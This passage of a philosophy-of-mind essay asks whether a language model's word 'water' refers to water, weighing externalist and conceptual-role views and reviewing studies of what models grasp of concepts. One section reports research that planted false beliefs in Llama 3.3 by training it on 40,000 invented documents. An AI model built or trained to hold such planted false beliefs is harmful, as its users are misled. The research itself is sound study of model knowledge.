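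On this view, the Twin Earth thought experiment also applies to language models. A model trained on English books from 1750 and a model trained on the matching books from Twin Earth could be identical inside, but the first model's "water" would refer to H2O and the second's to XYZ.

Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano. The example is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't rule out reference, but weaker evidence that machines can refer, because we assume that Izzy has a mind and means something by his messages.

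### Why water and not oxygen?

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history can't determine its reference by itself. He relies on a theory of explanation in which "why did this happen?" always means "why did this happen and not that?" A good answer names something that makes the difference. Suppose John has paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and only about one in ten of them. His syphilis didn't make paresis certain, but it explains why he got paresis and his friends José and Maryan, who never had syphilis, didn't.

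Ostertag then asks two questions about "water":

- Why does it refer to H2O and not to XYZ? H2O was present throughout the history of the word, and XYZ wasn't.
- Why does it refer to H2O and not to oxygen? Wherever there was H2O there was oxygen too, so the history of the word makes no difference between them.

Appealing to experts is little help with the second question. We may defer to chemists, who use "water" for pure samples of H2O and never for pure samples of oxygen, but chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, which isn't pure. If only their scientific usage counts, we have to explain how ordinary speakers defer to that usage alone, and we can't mention the speakers' beliefs, because the argument was supposed to do without them. Scientific usage also varies. Ostertag quotes Weisberg's example of a chemist who asks a colleague for more warm water. The usual mixture of isotopes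 will do in most experiments, but not in all. The appeal to experts helps even less with usage in 1750, when no expert knew what water consisted of.

This is the qua problem again, and it arises for Oscar as much as for a machine. We have to explain why his word stands for the liquid and not for the oxygen in it. Putnam's answer was that people teach the word by saying "this *liquid*", which relies on what the teacher has in mind. Ostertag therefore seems right that history alone is not enough to give a word its reference in the first place.

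But a model could borrow the reference that "water" already has instead of establishing it. People settled long ago that the word doesn't stand for oxygen, and a borrower takes over whatever they settled. So Ostertag's argument about oxygen is weaker against the claim that models borrow reference than against the claim that history creates it. On what borrowing requires, Ostertag relies on Kripke, who thought that it takes an intention. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if borrowing doesn't need them, but he doubts that either condition holds.

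### Napoleon the aardvark

In Kripke's view, someone borrows a name's reference only if, when he learns the name, he intends to use it for the same thing as the person he learned it from. If he hears of Napoleon and decides to give that name to his pet aardvark, he hasn't borrowed its reference.

Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require some intention, but insist that the intention can't be demanding. If Luke had to refer to whoever fitted his beliefs, he would have referred to Gödel. At most, he needs an implicit intention to use the name as other people do. Small children have this intention, although they couldn't explain what reference is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have it too, and warn against setting a standard for models that children would fail.

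Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even implicit intentions. They first use an example with the word "bat" to try to show that meaning depends on intentions. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they think she is talking about that. Yet what she said seems false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation.

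"Water" isn't ambiguous in this way, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. Any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, so something has to determine which one it belongs to. They think the speaker's implicit intention does this. Roughly, they mean that a thought with a certain content causes the words. For example, Sita's thought about a flying mammal leads her to say "bat".

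They give several reasons why nothing like this happens in a model:

- A model breaks text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and turns each token into numbers.
- It represents "bat" by the same numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket.
- The same type of system can process images, brain scans or proteins, and has no way of telling that its input is language.
- Training only ever teaches it to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to get the next token right.

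The reasons about "bat" and about training are weaker than they look. "Bat" enters the model as the same numbers whichever meaning it has, but each layer then adjusts them using the surrounding words, so the animal and the cricket bat end up with different representations. Developers also now train models by rewarding good answers and completed tasks, not only by having them match existing text. Neither point shows that a model intends to use "water" as English speakers do. But if an implicit intention is an internal state that represents water and causes the model to produce the word "water", we have to look inside models, not just at how they are trained, to find out whether they have one.

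### Borrowing without intentions

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give an account of reference that doesn't require the intention. They think philosophers have built accidental features of human beings into theories that ought to apply more widely. They start from Gareth Evans's idea that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information people associate with it. "Madagascar", for instance, seems to have been a name for part of the African mainland until European travellers misapplied it to the island. Nobody meant to change its reference, but almost all the information we now associate with the name comes from the island.

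Evans was thinking of information in people's minds. In Cappelen and Dever's version, a system can refer to the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. This plausibly lets a language model's "water" refer to water, since nearly everything people have written about water comes, directly or indirectly, from their dealings with the stuff in rivers, wells and taps.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many names have no single dominant source, or have the wrong one. Millions of men are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, then a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score has said something about the boxer. An example from Wheeler suggests a way out. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, and their bank sends automatic messages to "SAMUEL". Each message is about one of them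 in particular because of the form that person filled in at the bank, even though nobody there has either of them in mind. Similarly, a credit score could be about the customer whose records the system has just read. Cappelen and Dever would have to count more than the training data to say this, but they could do so without attributing intentions to the machine.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that not every effect represents its cause, and this objection is harder to answer. A puddle has rain as its dominant causal source, but it isn't about rain. Cappelen and Dever need to explain why what a model stores is information about water, not merely an effect of it.

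Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, suggests that statistics about which words surround "water" could count as the information, but his main argument follows Kripke more closely. It separates learning a word from using it later. People mostly use names automatically, so later uses require only that they don't intend to depart from what they learned. When they first learn a name, though, they need an intention that connects their future use to other people's past use. Koch thinks a model's design makes this connection instead, because engineers build models to go on using words as the training text uses them. A model couldn't decide to call an aardvark Napoleon against its training, so it doesn't need an intention to prevent this. Koch applies the argument to "water" too, since words for natural kinds spread from speaker to speaker as names do.

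Green (2025) objects in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that models do not use words just as people do. A person can look at a beach ball and call it red, or use words to apologise, whereas a model that handles only text can't see the ball and perhaps can't apologise. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that this makes no difference to reference. Kripke's theory was meant to allow for speakers who can't recognise what they are talking about, and someone who was unable to apologise could still use names. This reply seems right, and many current models can also process images.

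Green agrees with Koch that a model's words refer but thinks there is an easier way to show it. J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as words of a particular language, with its grammar. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka", which is Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means. As long as he treats the first word as a noun and the second as a verb, the sentence keeps its usual meaning. If dust settled in the shape of those letters, it would not form words. Models are very good at grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their ordinary meanings. The argument would also cover words such as "not" and "if", which nobody introduced by pointing at something.

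Koch answers that phatic acts need intentions too. Someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" hasn't said the word. Koch also makes up a name, "Buguhajorishka", and supposes that somebody happens to have it. He knows English grammar, but he hasn't referred to that person. This is a good objection, because grammar can't connect a word to one particular thing. Green could add that the speaker must have got the word from people who already use it, but then the word's history would mostly determine what it refers to, as it does for Koch.

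Wheeler rejects Koch's account of training. He says a model uses online posts only as data about word order, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring about their content. He supports this partly with ChatGPT's descriptions of itself, which are not strong evidence. The comparison also leaves out a lot, since counting the "and"s in Kant's books wouldn't enable anyone to answer questions about him. But *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* still concludes that a model's sentences can be true or false, because its designers meant it to produce true answers and succeeded. A thermostat has no intentions either, but the temperature reading it displays can be true.

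If Koch or Wheeler is right, the people who build a machine can supply what the machine lacks. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept something similar for photocopiers. A copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, because Carson had intentions and the machine preserved her words. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that even a model's new text may derive its meaning from human text in this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier preserves meaning only if it doesn't change the text much, and a model writes sentences that nobody has written before. That difference is serious for a whole sentence, but it seems less serious for a single word such as "water", which the model reuses unchanged and mostly combines with other words as people do.

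### People refer, words don't

The replies so far accept that words can refer, but Baggio and Murphy (2024) deny this in *On the referential capacity of language models*. They are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in the minds of speakers and listeners. Like Pietroski, they think that people use words to refer to things, but that the words themselves don't refer.

Baggio and Murphy object that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names and words for natural kinds. The history of the name "Peano" can lead back to Peano, but it is unclear what the history of "democracy" would lead back to, or which place "here" refers to when a model writes it. They also doubt that a model's tokens are the sort of thing that can have a history. For example, one of OpenAI's tokenisers splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and there is no tradition of using "lessness".

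These are good reasons not to extend the argument to all of language, but they hardly affect "water". It is a common word for a substance, so its history is at least as likely as any other word's to lead back to something in the world.

Baggio and Murphy have a deeper objection to the ant example. The trail in the sand and Luke's text message give a reader the same data, so they conclude that the difference lies in the reader, who suspects that Luke meant something and that the ants didn't. But things that look the same can differ in ways that don't depend on what we think of them. A good forgery of a banknote looks just like a real one, but its origin makes it a forgery even if nobody suspects it.

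Baggio and Murphy still want to be able to call a model's statements false. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, we should be able to check this against the facts. They suggest that the characters a model plays in conversation, though not the model itself, might count as members of our community. We could then treat "electron" in a machine's summary of a physics paper as referring to electrons. This removes much of their practical disagreement with Mandelkern and Linzen, because on both views someone who reads a model's sentence about water should check it against water.

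### Full reference with little understanding

Conceptual role and borrowed reference lead to different views about what a model has and what more training could add.

| Who or what produces "water" | Links to other concepts or words | What the word's history leads back to |
|---|---|---|
| Oscar in 1750 | many | H2O |
| Oscar's twin in 1750 | the same as Oscar's | XYZ |
| A chemist today | most of Oscar's and many more | H2O |
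| A language model that learned from text | many, all through words | H2O, if models can borrow reference |
| A phone keyboard that suggests "water" after "drinking" | one | H2O, if design is enough for borrowing |
| Ants in the sand | none | nothing |

Links can be added one at a time, and this is what Piantadosi and Hill mean when they say the discovery enriched the concept. But once a speaker has borrowed the word "water", it refers to water, and learning about hydrogen doesn't make it refer more fully. If borrowing determines reference, a small model that writes nonsense about water refers to it just as much as the best current model does. Gradual enrichment would then explain how a model comes to know more about water, but not how its word "water" comes to refer to water.

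Mandelkern and Linzen note that the reference of a model's words could still be indeterminate, because its training text comes from so many people that the model may belong to many communities at once. If cooks and chemists use "water" somewhat differently, a model that borrows the word from both inherits both uses. This indeterminacy concerns which things the word could stand for, and more training on the same mixture of text wouldn't necessarily resolve it.

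Koch's argument seems to have the awkward implication that the keyboard's "water" refers to water, since its makers also designed it to continue people's sentences in the way people do. He could accept this, since a printed label refers to what is in the bottle without understanding anything. Or he could require a borrower to make some of the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Mandelkern and Linzen consider a requirement like this and see no reason why models couldn't meet it. It would exclude the keyboard, but it would also make reference depend on conceptual role again. A system would need enough inferential links to count as a borrower, though any further links wouldn't change what its words referred to.

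*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that the appeal to history risks making reference "too thin", as if it were just a line from a model's output back through the training text to a person and then to a thing. It also argues that the appeal doesn't explain how inherited reference could guide what the model does. These objections are fair, though Mandelkern and Linzen never promised such an explanation. We can learn from the history of "water" what would make a model's sentence about water true, but not why the model wrote that sentence. Anyone who wants to know whether the model understands water will need to know why as well.

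### What each side has to say about Oscar

Mandelkern and Linzen have to hold that Oscar's word referred to H2O as completely as a chemist's does now. They call it "obviously wrong" to say that the meaning of "water" changed when people learned what water is made of, because scientists discovered that *water* is H2O. That is a good reason to think the word kept its reference. But chemists could still have given it an additional, stricter use afterwards, and the experiments with present-day speakers suggest that they did.

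Those who think borrowing a word's reference requires an intention can say that Oscar easily met this condition, because he meant to use "water" as his neighbours did, for the stuff in the well. On their view, his ignorance of chemistry doesn't matter, so comparing it to a model's ignorance doesn't help show that the model's "water" refers. Baggio and Murphy would say that Oscar referred to water but his word didn't, so the word had no reference for the discovery to preserve or revise.

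Piantadosi and Hill can explain why Oscar's word had meaning without saying that it referred to H2O. But they also need to explain how Oscar and Lavoisier could talk about the same liquid even though their ideas about it were so different. The easiest way is to add the word's history of use to their account, as a two-factor theory allows. The model's "water" might then refer to the same liquid as the human word while having only part of its conceptual role.

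Oscar could point to a bucket and say that "water" was for that, so he hardly had to borrow the word's reference from other people. A model without senses can't do this, so anyone who thinks that models borrow reference has a better example in a story that John Locke told in 1690 about a king of Siam. The Dutch ambassador told the king that water in Holland sometimes became so hard in winter that it could support an elephant. The king had never seen ice and decided that the ambassador was lying. He was wrong about frozen water, so he must have been thinking about it, although he knew of it only from what he had been told. A model that learned only from text is in this position with all water, frozen or not. But the king also knew ordinary water from experience, and he meant to talk about whatever the ambassador was talking about. People who disagree about whether borrowing reference requires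 such an intention will disagree about whether the model can do what he did.

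## What language models have of human concepts

Piantadosi and Hill consider it an empirical question how much of a word's conceptual role a model acquires by learning to predict text. In 2022 they thought studies had answered it "in a promising, partial affirmative". They also predicted that each improvement to the models would enrich what the models' words mean and bring them closer to people. Researchers have since compared many models with people, so we can check both claims.

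Many current models also learn from images and use tools such as search engines. Experiments on models that learned only from text are still useful because they isolate one source of learning. But they don't show what the best current models can do, and most of the models tested now have stronger successors.

### Which parts of a concept text supplies

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate 4,442 English words on scales that people had already used in two large surveys. Seven scales covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is and how easy it is to imagine what it stands for. Six measured how much people experience what the word stands for through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it with a particular part of the body.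 For example, a rater might judge how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or by using their torso.

People disagree somewhat about such ratings, so the researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows, for each model, the number of scales on which they found no credible evidence of lower agreement.

| Model | Learned from images | General qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Parts of the body (of 5) |
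|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | no | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Text seems to convey much of what people feel about things, probably because they write about flowers, for example, in cheerful sentences. It conveys much less about how people use their bodies. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe which parts of the body they use, or that such knowledge depends more on having a body. For example, people who write about fetching a bucket of water don't usually mention using their arms.

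A model's inability to smell doesn't fully explain a low score on smell, because the scales measure how people experience flowers, and a model could learn that from reading. A perfect score would show that a model knew which senses people use, but not that it knew what a flower smells like.

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains, and about 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same study, gives some of the correlations with people's average ratings. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for how much people experience a thing by sight, and from 0.38 to 0.58 for use of the feet and legs. Ratings for touch also improved, perhaps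 because how a thing looks is a clue to how it feels.

Piantadosi and Hill would expect roughly this, since a new source of input improved the parts of a concept related to it and some neighbouring parts. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images, and OpenAI has published little about the differences. Gemini also learned from images and video, and it still fell short of people on every sensory scale.

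### Colour without sight

The most encouraging evidence for learning about the senses from text has long come from colour, for which Piantadosi and Hill cite two studies from 2021. Abdou and colleagues found that a model trained on text had recovered key parts of how colours are arranged, with orange, for instance, between red and yellow. Patel and Pavlick found that models could match their own arrangement to the real one after only a few examples connecting words to actual colours. This suggests the models already had many of the right relations and mainly lacked the connection to what people see.

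Like language models, people blind from birth learn about colours largely from what others say. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. So language can evidently convey a lot about colour to someone who has never seen it.

However, a blind person has sources of information that a text-trained model lacks. Touch and internal sensations provide some information about what things look like, since the ratings for these senses are correlated with the ratings for sight. Blind people also need far less language than GPT-3, which learned from about as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. If blind people reach a similar understanding of colour after a few years of conversation, their other senses and their dealings with people presumably contribute.

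The comparison with blind people supports Piantadosi and Hill on colour, because much of the concept of colour consists of relations between colours. It is less useful for water, because blind people know water by touch and taste.

### What comes to mind unprompted

Ratings show what a model can report when asked about a particular feature. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) also tested what models produce when no feature is specified. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each. A person who hears "art", for example, may think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social life, and mere verbal association.

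They then measured how closely the models' mix of categories for each word matched people's. By their estimate, the mixes from two separate groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The best model reached about 0.38, GPT-5.4 reached 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. The models gave many more verbal associations than people did and mentioned feelings less often. A second experiment with different words gave nearly the same results.

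Part of the gap may arise because the human figure is for two groups, whereas ten runs of one model are more like one person answering ten times. One person's answers might not match a group's either. But if the models were only as idiosyncratic as individual people, they should also differ from one another, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour and taste, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human correlation. Larger models were better at this task but not reliably better at listing properties.

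So Piantadosi and Hill's prediction holds for what models can report about a concept, but not for what they produce unprompted. That matters for conceptual role, which is supposed to be a pattern of actual use. A link between art and awe that a model follows only when someone asks about feelings has a smaller part in its thinking than the same link has in ours. (Comparing finished models of different sizes doesn't show whether any one model acquires such links smoothly or in jumps during training.)

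### Adding images to a model that already has the word

Developers often make a model that handles images by training a finished language model further on pictures with text. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compares seven such models with the text-only models they came from. This is a cleaner test than comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, because the two models in each pair share an origin.

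The researchers studied taxonomic knowledge, such as the knowledge that a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. They gave models written descriptions of scenes and asked yes-or-no questions that replaced specific words with more general ones. For example, a description might mention a dog, and the question would ask about an animal. Although no pictures were involved, the image-trained model did better in six of the seven pairs. Most of these models did little better than chance without the descriptions, so they had not simply memorised the answers.

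Qin and her co-authors conclude that training with images hardly changed what the models knew about kinds of thing, but helped them use that knowledge. When asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. Every pair also scored at least 0.95 on a measure of how similarly the two models arranged concepts internally, where 1 means the same arrangement. The models did differ in how they represented questions that required this knowledge.

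This fits the idea of enrichment only in part. The old links survived, as they should, but the gain came from using them better, not from new ones. Models already learn taxonomy well from text, so images had little to add. Images might add more to a concept like water, whose appearance is harder to learn from words, and the ratings for visual features suggest that they do.

### Teaching a model one new fact

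Chemists who accepted that water contains hydrogen could infer that steam contains it too, and that they could extract hydrogen from river water. A new fact about something enriches a thinker's concept of it only if the thinker draws further conclusions like these, rather than just learning the sentence that states the fact.

Early attempts to insert facts into models mostly failed this test. *Memory in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that when researchers changed single facts by editing a model's internal settings, the models averaged less than 50 per cent on questions about related facts.

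In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared direct editing with two other methods. They tried to make Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion adjustable settings, accept 24 false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. The other two methods were putting the claim in the model's instructions and training the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers.

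The researchers then set tasks to which the claim was only indirectly relevant. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. The claim affected the answers after training on documents or when it was in the instructions, but not after direct editing. When another model argued against the claim, the model that had it only in its instructions often gave it up, while the one trained on documents usually defended it.

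Variety seems to make the difference. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of one description. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar result for single facts. Training a model to repeat one sentence left a large gap in accuracy on questions that required it to apply the fact, combine it with others or reason about what would happen if things were different. Varied examples narrowed the gap to 3 or 4 percentage points. Varied prompts for recalling and rephrasing the fact helped even without any worked applications.

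These results fit gradual enrichment well, with one exception. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, the model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false. It had gained a new link without losing the old one, and the task determined which one it used.

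The experiment also reverses the discovery about water. Llama had already learned the true law of gravity, so teaching it the false one was like persuading a modern chemist that water is an element. A closer match would be a model trained only on books from before Cavendish's experiments and then taught the new chemistry.

### Facts that a model can state but not build on

Whether new knowledge spreads also depends on how a model holds what it already knows. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this with an artificial relation:

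1. They took a relation the model already knew, such as which continent a place is in.
2. They gave each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia.
3. They taught the model that Paris goes with the crab, along with many similar pairs, but never mentioned continents.
4. They asked which animal goes with Munich.

A model that connects the new pairs to what it knows about continents should answer "crab". Across 11 models and 70 relations, models could learn this way with some relations but not others, even when they recalled both equally well. Mehri and Schütze call facts "active" if a model can build on them and "inert" if it can only recall them.

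The best predictor of success was how easily a simple formula could recover the original answer from the model's internal numbers before the new training. Within each model, its correlation with success was between 0.87 and 0.92. The correlation was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the relation, how often the places or other subjects appeared in text, and the number of examples and possible answers.

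A simple count of links gives too much weight to inert facts. If a model can state that Munich is in Europe but can't use this to learn anything else about Munich, the link contributes little to the concept's role. The result does support Piantadosi and Hill's advice to study how a model's internal states relate to one another, since those states predicted success better than the model's answers did.

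A model may also fail to combine two facts that it knows. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) examined 213 two-step questions built from the knowledge of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Such a question might ask for the capital of the country where someone was born. The questions were chosen to bring out the difficulty, and the model got about half of them wrong when it had to answer without first stating the intermediate fact, such as the country.

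Enriching a concept, rather than replacing it, also requires keeping most of its old links. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that changing one fact in a model made some of its correct answers wrong as far as five links away, and that this distant damage was more persistent in larger models. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, found similar effects when they tried eight methods of making a model forget a topic. All eight also harmed its knowledge of related topics, especially the closest ones. For example, removing virology could make a model worse at questions about allergies.

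People did not forget that water boils when they learned that it contains hydrogen. The damage in models shows that their knowledge is densely connected, as we would expect from a theory of conceptual role, but it is not enrichment. Both studies deliberately changed models that had already been trained, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when a model learns many things together in its original training.

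### Defining a haiku and failing to recognise one

The experiments that seem most damaging to the idea of partial understanding show models defining a concept correctly and then misapplying it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in this scheme, it supplies a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymes, it correctly answers no.

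Mancoridis and her colleagues reason that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person understands. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, its correct definition is much weaker evidence. They call the resulting illusion of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that were only façades.

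Seven models, tested on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. The table gives their overall failure rates on the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether something is an example | about 28%, where guessing would give 50% |
| Producing an example that meets certain conditions | 40% |
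| Editing something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

The published rate for the first task is 55 per cent, after the researchers doubled it so that guessing would count as 100 per cent. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the numbers look worse than they are. The post also halves the other two rates, though the researchers had doubled only the first. Its more important objection is that the study didn't give the same tasks to people. Students often memorise a definition for an exam and then can't apply it, so a correct definition isn't such good evidence of understanding in people either.

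That objection seems right, and without a human comparison we can't tell how unusual the models' failures are. Mancoridis and colleagues did consider whether a definition was too easy a test. When they looked only at cases in which a model had also classified several examples correctly, it did only modestly better on further examples. The post's author accepts that the failure rates are some evidence that models generalise badly, and doubts that people would fail as often.

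Even so, a model that can define a haiku but not reliably write one has part of the concept's role. Oscar had almost the opposite part, since he used "water" correctly every day but would have struggled to define it. Enrichment could start from either the definition or the use.

### Disagreeing with oneself

Incoherence is harder to fit into this picture, because if a concept's links change with how someone asks about it, new links have no single pattern to enrich. Mancoridis and colleagues measured incoherence by asking models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then asking, in a separate conversation, which it was. Without the doubling, GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32 per cent of the time. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, the rate was only about 2 per cent.

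This looks like progress, but DeepSeek-R1 still failed about half of the editing tasks. A model can apply a concept consistently but wrongly, just as the man who thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink may make the same mistake every time.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, 2026) ran related tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they had to confirm that their own example of a concept was valid, but only 0.60 when they had to confirm a list of examples. GPT-4o came close to perfect agreement on several of these tests, despite its poor result in the earlier study. How coherent a model appears therefore depends a good deal on the concepts and questions researchers choose.

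They also found that the more consistent models repeated more of the medical errors that doctors had identified, even after controlling for how much medicine the models knew. This pattern held across models but not across concepts within one model, and only ten models were tested. The finding is still a reason not to treat consistency as a measure of understanding.

Other studies from 2026 find that newer models still don't always use what they know:

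- *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Both were better at judging whether something belonged to a set than at listing the members. The size of the gap depended on the kind of set. On algorithmic sets it was 26 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 8 for Opus, but on numeric sets it was 4 for GPT-5.1 and 14 for Opus.
- *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found that a Llama model recognised what characters in a story knew or believed 99.4 per cent of the time. It was right only 27.5 per cent of the time when it had to predict or judge their behaviour. The researchers managed to close part of this gap.
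- *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) concludes that models know the terms well but have only a superficial grasp of how they relate to one another. They notice when a term appears in the wrong context, but they sometimes reject correct definitions.

People also find it easier to recognise things than to list them, so the gap between judging and listing is not unique to machines. The result about software terms is a bigger problem for Piantadosi and Hill, because relations between concepts are what a model is supposed to learn from text.

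The closest thing to a scientific discovery in these experiments is a test with invented laws of nature. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave such problems to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one problem, a quantity decays exponentially over time. In a typical failure, a model named this law correctly but then calculated the answer with a formula from ordinary physics.

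A chemist in the 1780s could have done the same, calling water a compound in one paragraph and reasoning with phlogiston in the next. Priestley gave several conflicting accounts of how much water his gases contained, and nobody concludes that he lacked a concept of water. Incoherence is therefore compatible with partial understanding, and it may be common while a new idea is displacing an old one. But Priestley was struggling with a question that divided the best chemists in Europe, whereas GPT-4o had just correctly explained how the rhyme scheme works.
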